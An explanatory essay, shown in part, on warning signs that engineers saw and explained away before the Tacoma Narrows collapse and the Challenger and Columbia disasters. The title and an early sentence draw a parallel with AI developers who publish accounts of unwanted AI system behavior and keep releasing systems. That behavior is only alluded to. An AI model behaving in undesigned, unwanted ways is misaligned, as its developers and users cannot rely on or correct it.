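# Warning signs explained away before engineering disasters, and whether the same is happening with AI

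## What a precursor anomaly is and why the tested range matters

A precursor anomaly is a fault or odd behavior that people notice in a machine or structure before a disaster, and that turns out to share part of its cause with the disaster. Engineers study these anomalies because they look like missed chances to prevent the disaster. But complicated systems behave oddly all the time, and most oddities don't lead to disaster.

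Three well-documented cases come from American engineering.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, then the third-longest suspension bridge in the world, twisted apart in the wind on November 7, 1940. Everyone on it got off alive, but a dog left in a car died. Workmen and engineers had watched the deck ripple up and down since May, two months before the bridge opened, according to the state transportation department's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*.

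The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters that two rubber rings, called O-rings, were meant to seal. Engineers had found the first burned O-ring in November 1981, after the second shuttle flight. The damage table compiled by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident lists eroded rings on most flights in 1984 and 1985.

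The shuttle Columbia broke up during reentry on February 1, 2003, again killing seven people, because a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Foam had been coming off the tank for two decades. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counts photographs of foam loss from 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures.

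In each case, competent people saw the fault months or years ahead and wrote it down, but the disaster happened anyway. The puzzle is why the warnings did so little good. A similar question arises with AI today, where developers publish accounts of behavior they neither designed nor wanted and then keep releasing systems.

### Anomalies, precursors and near misses

An anomaly is an observed departure from what a design, specification or theory predicts. The shuttle's written requirements allowed no debris from the critical zone of the fuel tank, apart from material lost to ordinary heating, so foam from that zone was an anomaly even on flights where it did no harm. A part can also be anomalous while meeting its specification. *White Paper on Definitions for and Approach to Anomaly Handling* (Leveson and Katz, 2004) gives the example of a batch of computer chips on a long-running test. One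 chip leaked under 2.5 milliamps on one of its supplies. The specification allowed 25 in total, so the chip would have passed a check against that limit alone. But the other chips from the same wafer clustered tightly around a different value, and when engineers investigated the outlier, they found a fault in it.

A precursor is an anomaly that shares part of its cause with a later disaster. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) has a narrower meaning, "events in the accident chain", which the Academy chose to keep a workshop from drifting into talk about culture and politics. Read literally, that leaves out the ring that burned in 1981, since it belonged to another flight and played no part in the events of January 28, 1986. What connects the two is hot gas reaching a seal that the designers had meant it never to touch. The wider definition keeps that connection,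 at a price: nobody can be certain that an anomaly is a precursor until the disaster has happened. In its handbook on the subject NASA (2011) therefore treats anomalies as candidates, and asks analysts to pick out the few that portend something worse. (Whether anyone can do so without the help of hindsight is a problem in its own right.)

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, either through luck or because some protection was left. In December 1988, debris from a booster's nose cap struck the shuttle Atlantis during launch. It left 707 marks and knocked off one of the tiles that protect the shuttle's skin from the heat of re-entry. By chance, the missing tile was over a thick aluminum plate that covered an antenna. The mission's commander, Robert "Hoot" Gibson, later told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that without the plate the heat might have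 burned through. The Academy describes a near miss as a progression that needed only one more event to become an accident, and counts it as an especially severe precursor. Not every precursor is a near miss, because an anomaly can be a precursor while several layers of protection are still intact.

### Why many measurements can say little

Hang an ordinary rubber band from a nail and add small weights. Suppose that each extra 50 grams makes it one centimeter longer, up to a stretch of five centimeters. The readings fall close to a straight line,

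$$F = kx,$$

where $F$ is the pull, $x$ the stretch and $k$ the stiffness of the band. Now repeat the whole thing a hundred times. Random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so the estimate of $k$ is ten times sharper than it was after one run, and the band looks like a very well understood object.

None of this work has much to do with when the band will snap. The breaking stretch, call it $x_b$, does not appear in the equation. All that the hundred runs establish about it is

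$$x_b > 5 \text{ cm},$$

and the first run had already established that. The later runs add only that wear has not yet brought $x_b$ down to five centimeters. The physical reason is that one process produces the pull at small stretches and another produces the break. Rubber consists of long tangled molecules, and at first the weights merely uncoil them. Much farther out the molecules are nearly straight, the load falls on the chemical bonds, the band turns stiff, and some small nick runs across it. Someone who extends the straight line to forty centimeters will predict a longer rubber band, when the right answer may be two pieces of one.

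The tested range is the set of conditions in which people have checked a system, or a model of it, against measurement. Here, that range is stretches from zero to five centimeters. A regime is a range of conditions in which one process dominates, so that one model describes what happens. Uncoiling is one regime and tearing is another. Water is a plainer example, because no number of experiments on pouring it at 20, 10 and 5 °C would prepare the experimenter for ice. Extrapolation is using a model or a record of success outside the tested range.

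Extrapolation can be reasonable. A stretch of six centimeters will very probably be fine, and engineers couldn't build anything new if they never went beyond their data. But measurements taken well inside a regime seldom show where it ends. Finding that limit requires a measurement near it or a theory of the process that takes over there.

A tested range also has more than one dimension. The person with the rubber band has tested it at room temperature, fresh from the packet and pulled slowly, and may not think of those as conditions. On the 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last, the temperature of the booster joints at launch ranged from 53 to 81 °F. The coldest joint in ground firings by Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, was at 40 °F. On Challenger's last launch, the joint was at 31 °F. The gap that the O-rings had to close was also outside experience. Early in 1979, two years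 before the first shuttle flew, Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, visited two seal manufacturers and wrote that officials at one of them considered the gap "larger than that covered by their experience".

Staying inside the tested range keeps a structure safe only if that range covers the variable that matters. In the autumn of 1940, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge stood steady in storms with winds of over 50 miles per hour. On the morning it fell, engineers near its east end measured 42 miles per hour, though fishermen near the west end thought the wind there was substantially stronger. Going by wind speed alone, the bridge was probably within limits it had already survived. But the deck stopped rippling and began to twist, and months of observing it ripple had provided data on a different kind of motion.

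People can also extrapolate without knowing it, most easily when someone else built the model. Boeing engineers used a computer program called Crater to predict what foam impacts would do to the shuttle, unaware of the program's limitations, according to the editors' introduction to one part of a NASA spaceflight history (2006). The historian whose argument the editors are summarizing blames the use of a computer, because someone working by hand would have had to look at where the figures came from.

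### Normalization of deviance

Normalization of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the step-by-step process by which an organization comes to accept a departure from its own standard. In her chapter in the same NASA volume, the process begins with damage that the design did not permit. Engineers inspect it, analyze it, calculate a safety margin and conclude that the part could take even more. Their decision becomes a precedent, so they compare later damage with the damage they have already accepted rather than with the specification. A flight without damage in between seems to show that a repair worked. If the damage becomes frequent, its regularity starts to make it seem like a predicted part of how the machine runs.

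Vaughan used "normalization of deviance" to describe people who had plenty of evidence of a problem and together drew the wrong conclusion from it. People often misapply the phrase to plain rule-breaking, such as a crew skipping its checklist. Vaughan herself began by expecting misconduct, as she told Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, but in the National Archives she found that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure. Nor was she describing concealment or a failure to look. She writes in *System Effects* that "everyone at the agency knew about the two problems and their histories," referring to the O-rings and the foam, and engineers inspected the damage after each flight and ran calculations on it.

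Vaughan probably goes a little too far in denying that rules were broken. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind normalisation of deviance* (2017) quotes her 1996 book on Challenger as ruling out "rule violations" altogether. The Commission found at least one. Managers at Marshall had placed a formal hold on launches because of the O-rings and did not report it to the next level of the program, although NASA's procedures required them to. Vaughan thinks the Commission misread NASA's rules more generally. But the concept of normalization of deviance does not depend on who is right, because an organization can break an occasional rule and still have normalized the fault through entirely legitimate steps.

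*History As Cause* (2003), a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's official report, applies the phrase "normalization of deviance" to both Challenger and Columbia in a section heading. Vaughan was on the board's staff and wrote most of the chapter, so the heading shows that the board accepted her reading, not that a second investigator reached it independently.

### Seen, understood, dismissed

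Popular accounts of these disasters fail to separate three claims: that people saw the anomaly, understood it, and dismissed it. Each claim needs its own evidence and calls for a different remedy. For example, better inspection doesn't help people who have already seen the fault and misjudged it.

In all three cases people saw the anomaly, but not everybody did. The largest pieces of foam came from the bipod ramp, a wedge, shaped by hand, where a strut joins the tank to the orbiter. The ramp is known to have shed foam on seven flights, including Columbia's last, and on two of them nobody noticed until the board asked NASA to go back through its old pictures. Nobody mentioned the 1981 O-ring damage at the top-level flight readiness review (the formal series of meetings at which NASA approves a launch) for the next flight. According to the Presidential Commission, the people who decided to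 launch Challenger did not know the recent history of the joint. This seems to conflict with Vaughan's remark that everyone at the agency knew. Her explanation is that senior officials depended on the project engineers for their analysis, so they could know that an O-ring problem existed without knowing how serious it was.

The cases differ in how well engineers understood the anomaly. F. Bert Farquharson, the University of Washington professor whom the bridge authority hired to study the Tacoma span, saw a twisting motion on his wind-tunnel model and judged that it would destroy the real bridge if it ever occurred there. His understanding was considerable but incomplete. According to WSDOT, as he watched the actual deck twist on the last morning, he believed it would settle down. Marshall's and Thiokol's engineers disagreed for years about how far the booster joint opened under pressure,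 and the test meant to resolve the question was unfinished when Challenger flew. There was hardly any theory of the foam loss, and NASA could not explain why the left bipod ramp lost foam while the right one, as far as anyone could tell, never did.

The claim that warnings were dismissed is the least accurate part of the familiar story. Nobody in charge at Tacoma dismissed the bridge's motion. The engineers tried hydraulic shock absorbers and then tie-down cables, and they paid for the wind-tunnel study. On the day the bridge fell, the state was drafting a contract for wind deflectors. The record on the O-rings is mixed. Thiokol set up a task force in August 1985 and drew up 43 possible redesigns for the type of joint that later failed, while NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived the hold on launches for one flight after another. The foam is the closest to a real dismissal, though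 NASA had spent years drilling vent holes in it and adjusting how workers applied it. In October 2002, a 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece came off the bipod ramp and gouged the insulation on a booster. NASA's photo analysts asked the program to classify the loss as an in-flight anomaly, the label for a problem that engineers must resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. The managers assigned a study instead and let its deadline slip until after Columbia was due back.

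## Tacoma Narrows: the motion people saw was not the motion that destroyed the bridge

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge had a main span of 2,800 feet and a deck only 39 feet wide. A solid steel girder, eight feet deep, ran along each edge of the deck. Clark Eldridge, the state's bridge engineer, had planned a steel truss 25 feet deep, an open lattice that would have let the wind through. Leon Moisseiff, a New York consultant who had worked on the Golden Gate Bridge, replaced it with the shallower girders. Vice's *The Strangest, Most Spectacular Bridge Collapse (And How We Got It Wrong)* puts the cost of his design at under $6 million, against $11 million for Eldridge's. Some engineers at the state highway department called the change "fundamentally unsound". The resulting bridge was light and very flexible, and it began to move before workmen had finished it.

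### Six months of vertical waves

From May 1940 onward, the deck moved up and down in waves along its length, while the road stayed level from curb to curb. *Twin Views of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge Collapse* (Fuller, Lang and Lang, 2000) includes an account by the physicist Franklin Miller, which gives the best figures. Most often the whole span rose and fell together eight times a minute, moving two feet at most. The largest waves measured about five feet from crest to trough and came 12 times a minute. Stronger winds made the waves quicker but not taller. The deck sometimes moved several feet in a breeze of 3 or 4 miles per hour, and at other times stayed still in winds of 35.

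The engineers tried three remedies on the bridge itself. In May they fitted hydraulic buffers at the towers, which made no noticeable difference and, by Miller's account, soon stopped working. In October they tied the side spans (the stretches between the towers and the shore) to anchorages with steel cables. These calmed the side spans but not the center span, and one of them snapped in a high wind on November 1. The engineers also ran short diagonal stays between the deck and the main cables at mid-span, in October according to WSDOT or during construction according to Miller. The stays did little to reduce the deck's wave motion.

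Meanwhile Professor Farquharson was testing two models in a wind tunnel at the University of Washington, a 1:200 model of the whole bridge and a 1:20 model of a section of the deck. Defense research took priority, so he did not finish until November 2. He blamed the solid girders and proposed either cutting holes in them to let the wind through or covering them with curved steel fairings to deflect it. The state chose the fairings. Eldridge expected to have enough of them up in ten days to steady the bridge against a south wind, and to cover both sides in 45 days.

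Five days after Farquharson finished, the wind was 38 miles per hour at 7:30 a.m. and 42 two hours later. Eldridge drove across at about 8:30 and found the center span moving less than on other days. By 9:30 the span was waving in eight or nine segments, about three feet from crest to trough. Farquharson counted 38 cycles a minute, according to the engineering magazine STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* (Miller gives 36). Shortly after ten o'clock the rate dropped to 14 cycles a minute and then 12, and the deck began to twist. One half of the span tilted left while the other tilted right, and the center line of the road stayed almost still. Estimates of the steepest tilt range from 35 to 45 degrees. At 11:02 a 600-foot piece of roadway fell out, and within eight minutes nearly all of the center span had fallen.

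Farquharson measured the 12 cycles a minute with a stopwatch. Most people who have watched the film on video have seen the deck twist faster, at 18 cycles a minute. Olson, Wolf and Hook worked out in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (2015) that the technicians who transferred the film had assumed the wrong camera speed.

### What the engineers thought they were curing

The state took the vertical waves seriously enough to spend $14,500 on the model study. But its engineers told local newspapers that the bounce was normal, and the bridge authority was looking for an insurance policy with a lower premium. Traffic kept crossing, and would have continued during the 45 days needed to install the fairings. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, engineers had already concluded that the vertical motion was self-limiting and unlikely to cause serious trouble.

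The engineers were right about the vertical motion. The federal board that investigated the collapse found no evidence that it had ever damaged the structure, although it had at times put high stresses on the girders. So the engineers were mostly dealing with discomfort and wear. Workmen chewed lemons against seasickness, drivers watched the car in front sink out of sight, and cables broke. However, WSDOT writes that the engineers took the bounce for "structural instability", and some of them may have been more worried than they let on. A gravel supplier, F. S. Heffernan, correctly bet a colleague that the bridge wouldn't last a year, but the engineers had no way to tell his hunch from any other.

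According to WSDOT, Farquharson saw his model twist during the studies that ended on November 2, before the collapse. APS, the American Physical Society, also describes occasional twisting in the models. His famous remark that such a motion would be the end of the real bridge is weaker evidence, because he made it to reporters afterwards. It also fits badly with what he did that day. At about 10:55, when the deck had been twisting for the better part of an hour, he walked out along it to rescue the dog. "I thought she would be able to fight it out," he later said of the bridge. He had certainly seen the dangerous motion in advance, but it is much less clear how firmly he believed it could happen to the full-sized bridge.

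The fairings might not have helped either. The federal board found the evidence inconclusive on whether they would have reduced the vertical waves, and found some evidence that they would have made the deck less stable against twisting. Cutting holes in the girders looks like the better choice, since Miller reports that later wind-tunnel tests showed a benefit. Anyone judging the two remedies by their effect on the vertical waves could easily have missed this.

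### How wind lifts a deck and how it twists one

The vertical waves began with vortices. When wind hits a blunt object such as an eight-foot girder, the air can't follow the surface around the corner. It breaks away and rolls up into swirls, which leave alternately from the top and the bottom. Each swirl is a patch of low pressure, so the deck feels a pull upward, then downward, then upward again. In a computer simulation of the bridge, Song, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, found that a motionless deck sheds these vortices at a frequency of

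$$f = 0.111\,\frac{U}{h},$$

where $U$ is the wind speed and $h$ the height of the girder. At 18 meters per second (40 miles per hour) and 2.4 meters, this comes to 0.83 cycles a second, or 50 a minute. That is in the neighborhood of the 38 that Farquharson counted, though hardly a perfect match. If the shedding frequency lies close to one of the deck's natural frequencies, the deck starts to move in time with it, which engineers call lock-in. A stronger wind sheds vortices faster and so excites a quicker wave. This explains why the frequency rose with the wind while the height of the waves did not.

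Lock-in can only make the waves so large. Miller explains that damping, the rate at which the motion loses energy, increases as the waves grow, until the deck loses as much energy in each cycle as the wind supplies. The waves then stay the same size for as long as the wind blows.

Twisting is different because the deck's own motion controls when the vortices form. The engineer Allan Larsen worked out a simple model of this in 2000, which Green and Unruh (2006) describe in *The failure of the Tacoma Bridge*. Suppose the deck is level and its windward edge is rising. A vortex forms on top of the deck, just behind the windward girder, and its low pressure pulls that edge further up. The vortex then drifts across the road at about a quarter of the wind's speed. By the time the windward edge starts down again, the vortex has crossed the center line and is pulling up on the leeward edge, which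 is now rising. Half a cycle later the same thing happens on the underside. Each pull is in the direction the deck is already moving, so it adds energy to the twisting.

In a slow wind, the vortex is still on the windward half of the deck when that edge turns downward, so its pull opposes the motion. The deck's energy gains and losses cancel when a vortex takes exactly one cycle to cross it. At Tacoma the deck was 39 feet wide and a cycle lasted five seconds, so the vortex would have to drift at 7.8 feet per second. The wind blows four times as fast as the vortex drifts. The threshold wind speed is therefore about 31 feet per second, or 21 miles per hour, which is half the wind speed on November 7.

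Green and Unruh found that Larsen's version agrees with wind-tunnel data near the threshold but not at wind speeds well above it. There, the vortex grows as the deck rises, and they needed a fuller model. They also found a few frames in the film of the bridge where dust from the crumbling concrete shows a large vortex rolling across the road.

This self-feeding motion is called torsional flutter. Miller compares it to bowing a violin. The player draws the bow steadily, and the string, not the bow, determines the note. In mathematical terms, let $\theta$ be the angle of the deck from level. MIT OpenCourseWare gives its motion, slightly simplified, as

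$$\ddot{\theta} + \bigl(b - a(U)\bigr)\,\dot{\theta} + \omega^2\theta = 0.$$

Here $\omega$ is the natural frequency of twisting in radians per second, $b$ is the damping from friction inside the structure, and $a(U)$ is the wind's contribution. In a light wind $a$ is negative, and the air helps to stop the deck from twisting. As the wind rises, $a$ passes through zero and keeps growing until it equals $b$ at the critical wind speed. Above that speed the bracket is negative, so the combined force adds to the twisting instead of opposing it.

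It is convenient to express the bracket as a net damping ratio, $\zeta = (b - a)/2\omega$. For small values of $\zeta$ the size of the twist after $n$ cycles is

$$A_n = A_0\,e^{-2\pi\zeta n}.$$

Suppose that the net damping is minus 1 percent, so $\zeta = -0.01$. (This is a number chosen for illustration, not a measurement from the bridge.) Each cycle is then about 6.5 percent larger than the one before, and the twist doubles in

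$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{2\pi \times 0.01} \approx 11 \text{ cycles}.$$

At 12 cycles a minute, each doubling takes 55 seconds. A tilt of one degree, which nobody on the bridge would have worried about, becomes 32 degrees after five doublings, in a little over four and a half minutes. According to WSDOT's timeline, the twisting was small at 10:03 and gigantic by 10:07.

If the net damping is plus 1 percent instead, a twist halves every 55 seconds, and small twists die away before anyone notices them. An observer would see a deck that doesn't twist, and would not know that a drop of two percentage points in damping would destroy it. Months of data on the vertical waves could not reveal this, because the vertical and twisting motions have separate damping. To find the critical wind speed, someone has to twist a deck or a model of one, time how fast the twist dies away, and repeat this at increasing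 wind speeds until the twist stops dying away.

The federal investigators had this measurement within about four months of the collapse. Scanlan (2002), in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity*, credits it to a Professor Dunn at Caltech, who tested a model of a section of the deck in a wind tunnel. The method was nearly within reach in 1940. By the middle and late 1930s, aircraft engineers had a firm theory of flutter for thin wings. That theory would not have applied to a blunt bridge deck, and Scanlan thinks a later attempt to apply it was a mistake. But a wind-tunnel test does not need the theory, and Farquharson already had a model of a section.

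### Resonance, flutter and what held the twisting back

Resonance did not destroy the bridge, though generations of physics students have learned that it did. Olson and colleagues trace the idea to a *New York Times* article published two days after the collapse. Resonance requires an outside push that repeats at the structure's own frequency, like well-timed pushes on a swing. A steady wind has no such rhythm, so the only possible source is the vortices that form as the wind passes the deck. In 1991 the engineers K. Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan pointed out in the *American Journal of Physics* that the frequencies do not match. In a 42-mile-per-hour wind the vortices should have come about once a second, but the deck was twisting once every five seconds. Resonance is a fair description of the vertical waves people had watched all summer, but the textbooks wrongly applied it to the twisting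 that came last.

Song and colleagues (including Woojin Kim and Haecheon Choi) tested the flutter account with a three-dimensional simulation of wind and bridge together. They started the bridge from rest in a wind of 18 meters per second. Vertical waves appeared first, at 0.78 cycles a second, and leveled off. Then a twist at 0.19 cycles a second grew exponentially and took over. The recorded values they compare these with are 0.60 to 0.63 and 0.18. They also changed one thing at a time, which nobody could do with the real bridge:

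- With the deck locked against vertical movement, the twist still grew, only slightly more slowly.
- With the deck locked against twisting, the vertical waves still leveled off.
- When they removed the wind partway through, neither motion grew any further.
- At 9 meters per second the twist grew, and at 8 it stayed under one degree.

In a rival group of theories, the twisting comes from the structure itself. Gianni Arioli and Filippo Gazzola calculated that a large enough vertical wave passes its energy into twisting even without wind. Song and colleagues simulated the bridge in wind using the same equations for the structure, and found that twisting began when the vertical waves held about a hundredth of the energy this theory requires. Their simulation leaves out structural damping and treats the air as far more viscous than it is, though they expect neither to change the pattern. Another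 structural theory, by P. J. McKenna, relies on the hanger cables going slack, but Green and Unruh object that Farquharson, who was on the deck, reported that they did not. On the evidence, flutter is by far the best explanation of why the twist grew.

It is less clear why the twisting started at ten o'clock that morning. A threshold of 8 to 9 meters per second is only 18 to 20 miles per hour, close to the 21 that follows from Larsen's reasoning, and the bridge had withstood stronger winds for months. In the simulation, the twisting overtook the vertical waves after little more than a minute, but the real deck had been moving in vertical waves since early morning before it began to twist. Something the simulation omits must have been holding the twisting back.

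The twisting most likely began with a failure at the diagonal stays at mid-span. Miller explains that these stays, when tight, resist the kind of twisting that destroyed the bridge. Photographs taken at 9:30 show them alternately going slack. At about ten o'clock, the clamp that joined them to the north cable began to slide back and forth along it over about 42 inches. The federal board was reasonably certain that this slip was the first failure and thought it probably set off the twisting.

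If so, the stays that engineers had installed to control one motion were also holding back a second motion that they weren't trying to stop, and the bridge's record on windy days showed only how it behaved with working stays. That would also make a disagreement among the sources less important. WSDOT and APS say the bridge stayed steady in winds of 50 miles per hour that autumn, while Miller writes that the wind on the last day was stronger than any before it. If Miller is right, the wind was outside the tested range; otherwise only the condition of the stays was, and nobody had thought of that as one of the conditions.

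The vertical waves were a precursor to the twisting, since a light, flexible deck with blunt sides produced both motions. But they were a different failure mode, and eliminating them might not have saved the bridge, since the simulated deck twisted without them. The board found that the vertical motion had put very high stresses on the mid-span stays, so the waves may have contributed to the collapse by wearing out the stays that were preventing the twist. In that case, the engineers were right that wear was a problem but didn't know which part's wear mattered.

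### Why nobody expected a twist

Moisseiff designed the bridge with deflection theory, the standard method for large suspension bridges. A heavy cable under tension resists being pulled out of shape, and the theory includes that resistance when calculating how far a load will bend the bridge. On a long span the cables supply most of the stiffness, so the calculation permits a thin deck. It includes the weight of the bridge, the traffic and a steady wind from the side. Because the calculation is static, it treats every speed as zero and so omits the term that mattered on November 7, which multiplies $\dot{\theta}$, the speed of the twist.

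The design passed, and the federal board found that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces engineers usually considered, including wind. But the board also concluded that the usual tests of static stiffness do not necessarily apply to dynamic forces. Frank Griggs writes in STRUCTURE that Moisseiff had taken the theory well beyond earlier practice, including his own. The girders' depth was only 1/350 of the span, and the deck's width was 1/72 of the span, which was unprecedented. The theory had been checked on wider and heavier bridges, but it was now being used where a different process could dominate.

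Reports from other bridges made the motion seem less strange. In the summer of 1939, engineers in Washington heard rumors of small waves on the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York, another Moisseiff design, which had opened that April. When they asked Moisseiff, he admitted that it and David Steinman's Deer Isle Bridge in Maine both moved in a similar way, though much less. The engineers could have taken this as a sign that something was wrong with the whole style of design. But both bridges were standing and in use, and the state's public line that the bounce was normal fits the more comforting interpretation. The Bronx-Whitestone never fell, and many accepted oddities turn out to be just as harmless. Still, the comparison was weak evidence that the Tacoma bridge was safe, because a bridge that moves less may be further from its limit, and three bridges in the same slender style, all stiffened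 with shallow girders, are not independent tests.

Fuller and colleagues list ten suspension bridges that wind or other oscillating forces destroyed between 1818 and 1889, three of them built by the English builder Sir Samuel Brown. John Roebling took wind into account when he designed the Brooklyn Bridge, which opened in 1883. But by the 1930s, according to WSDOT, leading designers blamed the old failures on heavy traffic and bad workmanship. The historian David Billington found that they showed almost no recognition that wind could make a deck move vertically. Four months after the Tacoma Narrows collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, reviewed the nineteenth-century cases in *Engineering News-Record* and concluded that the profession had forgotten them.

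The federal board's explanation is slightly different, and probably closer to the truth. It wrote of forces that had "proven disastrous in the past" to lighter and shorter bridges, and said that nobody had realized they would affect one as big as Tacoma Narrows. The longest bridge on the list of ten spanned 1,260 feet, less than half the span of Tacoma Narrows. On this account, engineers knew that wind had wrecked bridges but assumed that size gave protection, when they should have compared stiffness. Othmar Ammann, a board member and one of the leading designers of the period, later wrote that neither theory nor experience is an adequate guide for structures of a new magnitude. That excuses his profession somewhat too easily. Theory was no help, but engineers had ten wrecked bridges to learn from, and by early November a model in Seattle had already twisted.

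## The shuttle's O-rings: an erosion limit that held for only one kind of leak

The engineers at Tacoma studied a different kind of motion from the one that destroyed the bridge. The engineers in charge of the shuttle's boosters made a similar mistake when they set a numerical limit for O-ring erosion. They calculated the most damage that hot gas could do to an O-ring, tested a ring with slightly more damage than that, and found that it still held. The limit was reasonable, but it applied only to a ring that had already sealed.

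### A seal that had to move

Thiokol made each booster in Utah and sent it to Florida by rail as four steel segments packed with solid propellant. Workers at the launch site stacked the segments, connecting them at "field joints." At each field joint, a steel tongue (the tang) on the upper segment slid into a groove (the clevis) on the lower one, and 177 steel pins held the two together. Two O-rings, each 0.280 inch thick, circled the booster one behind the other in the wall of the clevis. The primary ring was nearer the burning propellant, and the secondary ring was its backup. Putty between the propellant and the rings kept the heat off the rubber. A separate joint with its own pair of rings attached the nozzle.

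The joint was designed to seal through a combination of gas pressure and the squeeze of the metal parts on the rings. At ignition, gas would push on the putty, the putty would compress the air behind it, and the air would push the primary ring across its groove and into the gap between tang and clevis. If the primary ring failed, the pressure would push the secondary ring into place in the same way. The ring had to move quickly, because the pressure was also bending the steel around it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the gap began to widen at ignition and was fully open after about 600 milliseconds. Ideally, a ring would seat within the first 100 to 200 milliseconds.

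Thiokol's designers had calculated that pressure would close the gap between the tang and the inner wall of the clevis. In September 1977, engineers filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor, and the two parts bent away from each other instead. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall Space Flight Center, explains that the joint was thicker and stiffer than the case wall on either side, so when the wall bulged outward, it levered the joint open. Engineers called this joint rotation. Arnold Thompson, who supervised structures at Thiokol, remembered an opening of up to 0.052 inch at the primary O-ring.

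Thiokol argued that the leaks weren't a concern because they appeared only in the last few of 20 pressure cycles on the same rings. Its engineers thought the repeated cycles had worked the rubber into the gap until it was cut, which wouldn't happen in a motor that fires once. That may well explain the leaks, but it doesn't explain why the joint opened. In test-stand firings in 1978 and 1980, the joint again moved more than Thiokol had predicted.

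### A backup that managers kept counting on

Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable" and that Thiokol should redesign the tang. He then wrote two memos that his branch chief, John Miller, signed. In the January 1978 memo, he warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". In the January 1979 memo, he called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable", partly because joint rotation could lift the metal clear of the secondary O-ring. The Commission found no evidence that the engineer who received the memos replied to Miller.

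Marshall's managers could weigh Ray's evidence against ground tests. Between 1977 and 1980 Thiokol fired seven full-size motors, and no gas leaked from the joints. But these tests were easier on the rings than a launch. *Power to Explore* reports that after assembling a test motor, engineers crawled through the hollow center of the propellant and packed extra putty into any holes they found. Nobody did this for a flight, and it turned out that hot gas reached the rings through holes in the putty.

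In November 1980, NASA classified the field joint as Criticality 1R, the category for parts that have a backup but whose total failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA acknowledged in the same entry that nobody knew whether the backup would seal above roughly 40 percent of maximum pressure. A year later, on the second flight, STS-2, gas burned 0.053 inch into a primary ring, the deepest erosion found in a field joint on any recovered booster. Thiokol suspected that holes in the putty were the cause, and Marshall did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system.

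New tests in 1982 convinced Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the secondary ring. That December they moved the joint to Criticality 1, the category for parts with no backup. The shuttle now violated a NASA requirement that such a system survive one failure, so headquarters approved a waiver on March 28, 1983, a week before the next launch.

The reclassification changed few minds. Glynn Lunney, who had managed the shuttle program in Houston, told the Commission he had expected two working seals unless the manufacturing tolerances in a joint all combined unfavorably. When asked whether experience had shown this, he said he knew of none that had. *Power to Explore* defends the managers, noting that nearly all the engineers at Marshall and Thiokol agreed with Lunney, that some tests supported them, and that they saw the reclassification as allowing for a rare worst case. They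 were probably sincere, but that means the reclassification had almost no practical effect. Managers had formally stopped counting the secondary ring as a backup, yet they still cited it as one whenever they needed to justify a flight.

### Ninety thousandths of an inch

Erosion was rare until February 1984, when mission 41-B came back with one damaged primary ring in a field joint and another in a nozzle joint. Marshall's problem report described the field joint damage as a charred patch about an inch long and 0.03 to 0.05 inch deep. Thiokol responded with an argument that managers relied on for the next two years. It calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inch missing had sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi), at least twice the pressure in the motor. Thiokol argued that the next flight could go ahead because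 a ring could still seal after losing more rubber than the calculated maximum.

NASA headquarters accepted this on March 30, 1984. *Power to Explore* points out that Marshall had replaced its original standard of no erosion with one of acceptable erosion. The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". This is a little unfair to the 1984 argument, which also used a calculation and an experiment.

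There was a good physical reason to expect a maximum. The rings eroded where gas had found a hole in the putty and struck the rubber as a jet. If the ring has already sealed, the space between the putty and the ring is a dead end. Gas rushes in until the pressure there matches the pressure in the motor, and then the jet stops. As a rough approximation (a simplification, not Thiokol's own formula), the depth of the erosion is

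$$d \approx r\,\frac{V}{q},$$

where $r$ is the rate at which the jet removes rubber, $V$ is the volume to fill and $q$ is the rate at which gas comes through the hole. A small space fills quickly, so the damage is shallow. Thiokol's tests in 1984 fit this picture, since the damage was worse when the hole was smaller or the space behind it larger. The damage that a jet does to a ring that has already sealed is called impingement erosion.

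Blow-by is hot gas passing a ring that has not yet sealed, so the space is no longer a dead end. The gas also has to fill the volume between the two rings, which takes longer, and if the second ring doesn't seal either, the gas keeps escaping to the outside. $V$ in the formula then has no upper limit. The rate $r$ also rises. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's O-ring specialist, testified that rubber disappears "much, much faster" when gas is streaming around the ring. He described a race between erosion and sealing.

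So the 0.090-inch maximum didn't cover blow-by, which was a different kind of leak. The laboratory test didn't justify extending it to blow-by, because the test showed that a thinned ring could hold pressure, but not that a ring would get into position before the gap had opened.

Even for impingement erosion, the predicted maximum was only 0.005 inch below what the laboratory ring had survived. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Commission and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*. It describes a model in which erosion increases as the 0.58 power of the heat. The model's makers got the exponent by drawing a line through data on a similar material. Some points were twice as high as the line and others half as high. If the predicted maximum of 0.090 inch was uncertain by the same factor, the real maximum could have been 0.180 inch,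 nearly double what the laboratory ring had survived. Thiokol called its analysis conservative and may have already allowed for some error, but the margin left little room for more.

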